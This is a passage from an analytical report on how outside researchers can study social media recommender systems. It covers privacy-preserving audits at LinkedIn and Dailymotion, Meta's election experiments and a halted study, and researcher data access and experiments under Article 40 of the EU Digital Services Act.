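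LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project that makes differential privacy software. Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately favour sexually suggestive videos. They also found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

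The trial was a technical achievement because four outsiders studied two companies' private data without receiving a copy. The companies also avoided much of the usual legal work. The UK case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That conclusion is too strong for a trial on two willing platforms, especially since the same case study warns that companies could not yet use PySyft on private data without OpenMined's help.

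The initiative made almost no progress on Knott's own question. New Zealand had paid for tools to analyse how algorithms influence the spread of terrorist content, but none of the analyses that OpenMined lists concerns such content. The analyses also describe only what the systems recommended, so they cannot show whether the recommendations changed anyone's behaviour. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the project, *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), reports that the first phase is complete and that the participants hope to build a global research network.

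Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far, the company that owned the data could approve or deny each question a researcher asked. Researchers also have to trust that the company has loaded complete and genuine records. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions could detect when a company deletes logs or uses a different algorithm for the audit. This would replace some of the checking an embedded researcher would do.

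### Meta's election experiments

Meta had already worked with outside academics on much larger experiments. In the one closest to Knott's proposal, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied consenting American users around the 2020 presidential election, about 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order while the rest kept the usual algorithmic feed. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But using surveys, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key political attitudes.

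The experiment had much of what Knott asks for: outside researchers, random assignment, a pre-registered plan and a scientific paper. It is good evidence that switching off the algorithm for three months does little to change ordinary users' politics, but much weaker evidence about extremism, because the participants were volunteers and the researchers looked at average attitudes. Three months may also be too short to detect the slow drift that worries Knott.

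Michael Wagner, the project's official independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, calling it "independence by permission". In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) apply his phrase to an arrangement in which researchers state hypotheses and the platform tests them. They say platforms suggested this to them as an alternative to sharing data directly. The phrase also fits much of Knott's fact-finding study, since the company decides whether to admit an embedded researcher at all.

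In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues made a more specific criticism. They found that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election and that the published research had not disclosed this. According to Pierri and colleagues, the research therefore made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are. Pierri and colleagues call the analysis by Bagchi and colleagues independent. Przemyslaw Grabowicz co-wrote both texts, so he is not a neutral judge of the analysis, although neither text indicates that he was part of Meta's collaboration.

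Meta assigned users at random, so the undisclosed changes do not invalidate the comparison between the two feeds as they were in late 2020. But they make it risky to generalise the results to other times. If the changes removed a lot of misinformation from the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than in an ordinary month.

Pre-registration could not have prevented this, because it commits researchers to a method but doesn't stop engineers from changing the product during the study. An embedded researcher with access to the record of updates to the ranking system could have noticed the changes, so Knott's study would need an agreement that gives her this record and requires the final paper to report any important change. An A/B test between two algorithms would not remove the problem, since an emergency measure applied to both could shrink the difference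 between them.

### Research that companies can stop

Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a study that Meta never published. US school districts suing the company allege that in 2020 its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Reuters reported that, according to the filing, Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

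Meta may be right that the method was flawed, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may say they feel better because they expected to. But this is a reason to publish the result with a warning, or to run a better study. If Meta had pre-registered the project and promised to publish whatever it found, outsiders could have judged both the result and the objection. An embedded researcher could also have told the public that the company had halted the work, if her non-disclosure agreement allowed it. Neither safeguard helps when a company conducts a study entirely in private.

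Even an honest company has little incentive to take part, because any harm it finds may become evidence in a lawsuit, and it has nothing to disclose if it never looks. This may be why the pilots at LinkedIn and Dailymotion dealt with fairly safe subjects such as job postings and suggestive videos. In 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of only one project in which academics were working inside a platform to experiment with changes to its recommender system. Jonathan Stray and Gillian Hadfield led it with Meta, and its first experiment tried to increase social support among Facebook users, a benefit any company would be happy to report.

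Twitter is the best counterexample, since it published the unflattering results of its political experiment. But a new owner can reverse a company's decision to be open.

Pre-registration and embedded researchers don't help when a company refuses to take part. Several platforms that Pierri and colleagues met were reluctant to share data directly, and some alluded to legal action against researchers. Knott and colleagues suggested in 2022 that company engineers join the discussions and that an independent regulator coordinate the pilots. Better coordination might have saved the GIFCT meetings, but Meta, Google and TikTok could still have stayed away. Beers and Toner, who are otherwise optimistic about OpenMined's software, conclude that legislation should require companies to allow important research even when the companies would prefer to decline it.

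## What EU law gives researchers and auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already does part of what Knott proposes. It puts its heaviest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Meta, Google and TikTok, which stayed out of the Christchurch Call's project, all run services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

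### Risk assessments and audits

Article 34 of the Act requires each of these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including risks from its algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children, so they cover TVEC. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds, and lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one way to do so.

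A company can apparently meet both duties without running any randomised experiments. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of systemic risk or method for measuring it, so platforms may have a "first player's advantage" in deciding both. A company could report how much terrorist content it removed without asking whether its recommender system had made more people look for it.

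Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. The Commission's 2023 rules for these audits allow auditors to carry out tests, and Knott and colleagues note that these can include "measurements, experiments or other checks". So auditors may already experiment on a platform. But their job is to judge whether the company has obeyed the law, and they can often do that by reading documents and interviewing staff. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the public reports of the results legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

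### What Knott and colleagues asked for

In May 2024 the Commission was still drafting its detailed rules for Article 40, on researchers' access to data. In their policy brief, Knott and colleagues asked that these rules let approved outside researchers reanalyse the logs of the platforms' old A/B tests and start new ones, with users' consent and an ethics review. They want experiments to test remedies as well as find risks. In 2021, for instance, an Instagram A/B test showed that hiding the number of likes on posts lowered a score for negative social comparison by 2%.

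Knott and colleagues also argue in the brief that researchers need a right to experiment that matches the one the audit rules give auditors, so that they can work out the methods auditors will use. Their reasoning is that auditors are not researchers, so their experiments have to follow methods that researchers have already established.

This argument is partly convincing. Auditors need research on methods, because no standard procedure exists for measuring whether a recommender system draws people towards TVEC, and an auditor with an annual deadline is unlikely to invent one. It is less clear that this research requires a right to experiment on every large platform, since researchers could develop much of the method using old tests, browser extensions or the systems of a willing company.

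In June 2024 Knott and Pedreschi repeated the demand in a paper with Jonathan Stray and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and other researchers and civil society groups signed it. They asked for access to the companies' experimental methods and for the ability to run new experiments. The Forum on Information and Democracy, a non-profit organisation, backed the call, but its endorsement was not quite independent, since Knott and Stray had both served on its AI working group. Stray joined the call although he had objected to measuring a single harm, so one can evidently doubt Knott's choice of metric and still want outsiders to be able to experiment.

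Knott also suggested in 2022 that a regulatory body should stand between companies and governments. This separation is valuable for TVEC because a government with direct access to the logs could identify citizens who view extremist material. The DSA has created a similar body in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, an independent regulator that receives researchers' applications and passes the acceptable ones to the platforms. But the coordinators handle requests for data. To oversee experiments, they would need staff who could judge whether a proposed test was feasible and whether the company had run it properly.

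### From application to data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they ask the platform for data that are already publicly accessible, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), they can obtain non-public data, but a regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers" for a particular project. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, matters most because many of the companies have their European base there. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

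Suppose a researcher at a Dutch university wants the logs of an old A/B test on Instagram, to find out whether one version of the recommender system led more people to search for terrorist videos. She first considers whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to do, and checks the data catalogue that Meta must publish. Then she applies through an online portal to either the Dutch or the Irish regulator. If she chooses the Dutch regulator, it assesses her application and forwards it to the Irish regulator, which makes the decision.

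A researcher requesting data has to prove that she works for a research organisation, disclose her funding, declare that she is independent of commercial interests and promise to publish her results for free. She also has to describe the data, justify the amount and the period she wants, and explain how she will keep the data safe. The security plan may well be the hardest part if the data shows who searched for terrorist videos.

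Most of the remaining steps come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act on data access. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it agrees, it sends Meta a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access. The researcher may receive a copy of the data or have to analyse them in a secure computing environment that Meta or a third party runs.

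Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. If Meta still objects, it can ask for mediation at its own cost. The regulator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. If every step took the maximum time, a disputed request would take about eight months, or longer if the regulator asked for more time.

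When Meta gives a researcher access, it must include the documentation she needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs, which record changes to a system. This is an improvement on Meta's election experiments, in which the company did not disclose temporary changes to its algorithms.

### Past tests and new ones

The delegated act gives Knott and colleagues half of what they wanted. Its preamble lists "the results of A/B tests" among the data that researchers can request. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller, that other researchers had called for data on platforms' internal testing during the Commission's consultations.

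How useful this is depends on what "results" means. A company's summary of an old test may include clicks and time spent, but probably not engagement with TVEC, because nobody was measuring it. To measure a new outcome, a researcher needs the logs and a record of which version each user received. The same passage of the preamble also lists histories of what individual users saw and how they responded, so she has good grounds to ask for both the logs and the version record. She could then do on another platform what Huszár and colleagues did at Twitter.

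A reluctant company could still dispute the request by arguing over what "data" means. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and platforms prefer to read it as meaning aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A company could also object that the preamble refers to testing new features "prior to their deployment", whereas Twitter's control group stayed in place for years after the personalised feed arrived. This second objection should fail, because the items listed in the preamble are only examples.

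Nothing in the European Commission's delegated act allows a researcher or a regulator to require a platform to run a new experiment. The act covers data "held by" the platforms, and a platform can resist a request by showing that the data do not exist, as is the case for an experiment that has not been run. The regulator must consider whether a lack of data is permanent or temporary, so an applicant might argue that a company that runs A/B tests all the time lacks the result only temporarily. That argument would probably fail, because it would turn a duty to share data into a duty to produce them.

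The Commission may not have had the power to meet the demand that outsiders be allowed to alter what users see. Article 40(4) of the DSA obliges platforms to provide access to data, and the Act authorises the Commission only to set the conditions and procedures for that access. A delegated act cannot change the essential parts of the law it supplements. Giving outsiders control over what users see looks like such a change, so Knott and colleagues probably need the EU's legislators to amend the DSA.

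There might be a way round this in individual cases. A company under investigation can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, as AliExpress did in 2025 on matters including public data. A social media company could perhaps commit to an independently checked A/B test of its recommender system. However, the company would have to offer this and the Commission would have to be interested, and no researcher could start the process.

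### Objections to mandated experiments

Hunt Allcott, an economist who has run experiments in which people stopped using Facebook, doubts that a regulator could mandate experiments without the platforms' real cooperation. His objection is strong because an experiment requires engineers to build a new version of the system, assign users correctly and keep the test running for months, and they can do all of this slowly or badly without refusing. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has handed over a file, but not whether it has done this work properly.

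The comparison with medical trials does not help here, because a drug company needs a successful trial to sell its drug, while Meta can release a new recommender system without such a trial.

Platforms already run A/B tests, so a regulator would not be demanding anything unusual. Outsiders could detect the cruder kinds of obstruction. For example, if the company had assigned users at random, the groups should have behaved similarly before the test began. It would be much harder to prove that engineers had put too little effort into a safer recommender system, and the company would benefit if that version performed poorly. Allcott's doubt therefore applies much more to tests of new designs than to tests that compare two versions the company already has.

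Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since an A/B test can measure an algorithm's effects without revealing its code. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are also not automatically grounds for refusing data, though they may justify tighter access conditions. But a researcher designing a new version of the algorithm would need to know more about how the current one works.

Security deserves more weight, because detailed records of how a platform recognises terrorist content could help people evade detection. Under the delegated act, a platform has to substantiate this risk. The regulator then considers how likely and how severe it is, and whether the conditions of access already address it. A secure computing environment should be enough in most cases, because the researcher needs to count engagement with TVEC and rarely needs to know how the classifier found it.

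Researchers also have to specify data they cannot see. They must show that the data are "necessary and proportionate" to their project. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that outsiders know too little about the platforms to do this precisely, and want regulators to accept broad requests, including for data on how a whole platform operates. A narrow sample of users can easily miss polarisation, for instance, because it depends on where people stand relative to one another.

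The difficulty is acute for A/B tests, because only the company knows which tests it has run. A researcher might spend months justifying a request for a comparison that never took place. Botero Arcila and colleagues regret that the final delegated act dropped a draft requirement for platforms to give an overview of their data. The final act does require a public catalogue of data, but the catalogue need not be complete and should focus on risks the company itself has identified. According to Bruns, the catalogues were still highly superficial in September 2026. A useful catalogue would list past A/B tests, with their dates, the number of users and the feature that varied.

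The right to start experiments would remove some of this guesswork, because researchers would decide what to vary and record before any data existed. They might also need less personal data. Broad access to a platform's records is hard to reconcile with users' privacy, but researchers can often answer an experiment's question with a few totals for each group.

### The first year of access

Researchers have been able to apply under Article 40(4) since late October 2025. By 19 May 2026, the regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that the regulators had not yet approved any.

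On the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted unpublished records, as well as public posts that TikTok's research tools had failed to supply. They applied through the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts. The Irish regulator found that the applicants had not shown enough about their independence, their security measures, their need for the data or their plans for publication. It also found that they had not proved they were eligible researchers, although they worked full time at two universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

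The team is unusually candid about its mistakes. It applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance, though two members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work. The researchers now advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also wonder whether findings from very sensitive data can go through ordinary peer review, since reviewers could not see the data. A study of TVEC would face the same problem, and Knott's embedded researcher could help by checking the analysis on the reviewers' behalf.

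The Commission has so far enforced the other route, Article 40(12). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and poor advertising records, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. On research, the Commission found that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked scraping (the automated collection of public pages). Under the decision, platforms cannot use contracts to ban researchers from scraping, as Digital Watch explains in *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

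In October 2025 the Commission had also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. According to Bruns, X has rejected about three quarters of applications for access, while TikTok has approved about the same share. Meta's form has 53 questions, including one about the applicant's date of birth, as Tech Policy Press reports in *In Critical Condition*. Even researchers who are approved may get poor data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface incomplete and buggy.

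None of these cases concerns recommender experiments or other non-public data. If anything, enforcement has strengthened the external methods that Knott considers inadequate, because researchers can now collect public posts with less fear of a lawsuit.

The US government opposes the Act, which it presents as censorship and an attack on American companies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio condemned the fine against X in those terms. Later in December 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the Act, and on four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. This opposition makes it politically difficult to amend the Act to let outsiders experiment on American platforms. It could also deter individual researchers, especially those who work in the United States or often travel there.

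### The Social Data Science Alliance

Knott has meanwhile turned to what researchers should ask for under existing law. He helped found the Social Data Science Alliance, which coordinates research under Article 40. It had 79 members and five supporting organisations when Knott, Grabowicz and colleagues described it in *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?* Its first project was a survey asking members which questions are most important to study with non-public data. They suggested well over a hundred, and the Alliance published a first summary in December 2025 as *What are the important research questions to ask about VLOPs*.

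Knott and colleagues sort the questions by three activities inside a company. Technical teams train and adjust the algorithms, the company monitors the effects on its users, and executives set policies in response. Under each heading, they separate questions about recommender systems from those about content moderation. Many questions differ only in their details, so the classification uses variables: U for a group of users, C for a category of content and E for a kind of event. For example, the question "How often does U see C during E?" could be about young adults (U), dangerous speech (C) and an election (E).

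A researcher can answer that question from a platform's ordinary records, provided the researcher and the platform mean the same thing by "dangerous speech". Many members therefore wanted to know how platforms classify users, content and events, and Knott and colleagues suggest that the data catalogues might include these definitions.

Researchers need an A/B test to find out whether young adults would see less dangerous speech if the platform trained its recommender system for something other than engagement, because ordinary records cannot show this. If the company has already run a suitable test, a vetted researcher can ask for the results. Otherwise, the DSA gives her no way to get an answer.

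Even with a right to experiment, researchers would have to choose their questions carefully. Asking one such question for every combination of ten user groups, ten content categories and five kinds of event would produce 500 questions, far more than reviewers could approve. The survey is a sensible place to start, but it records what the Alliance's own members want to know, and the users who would take part in the tests might choose other questions.
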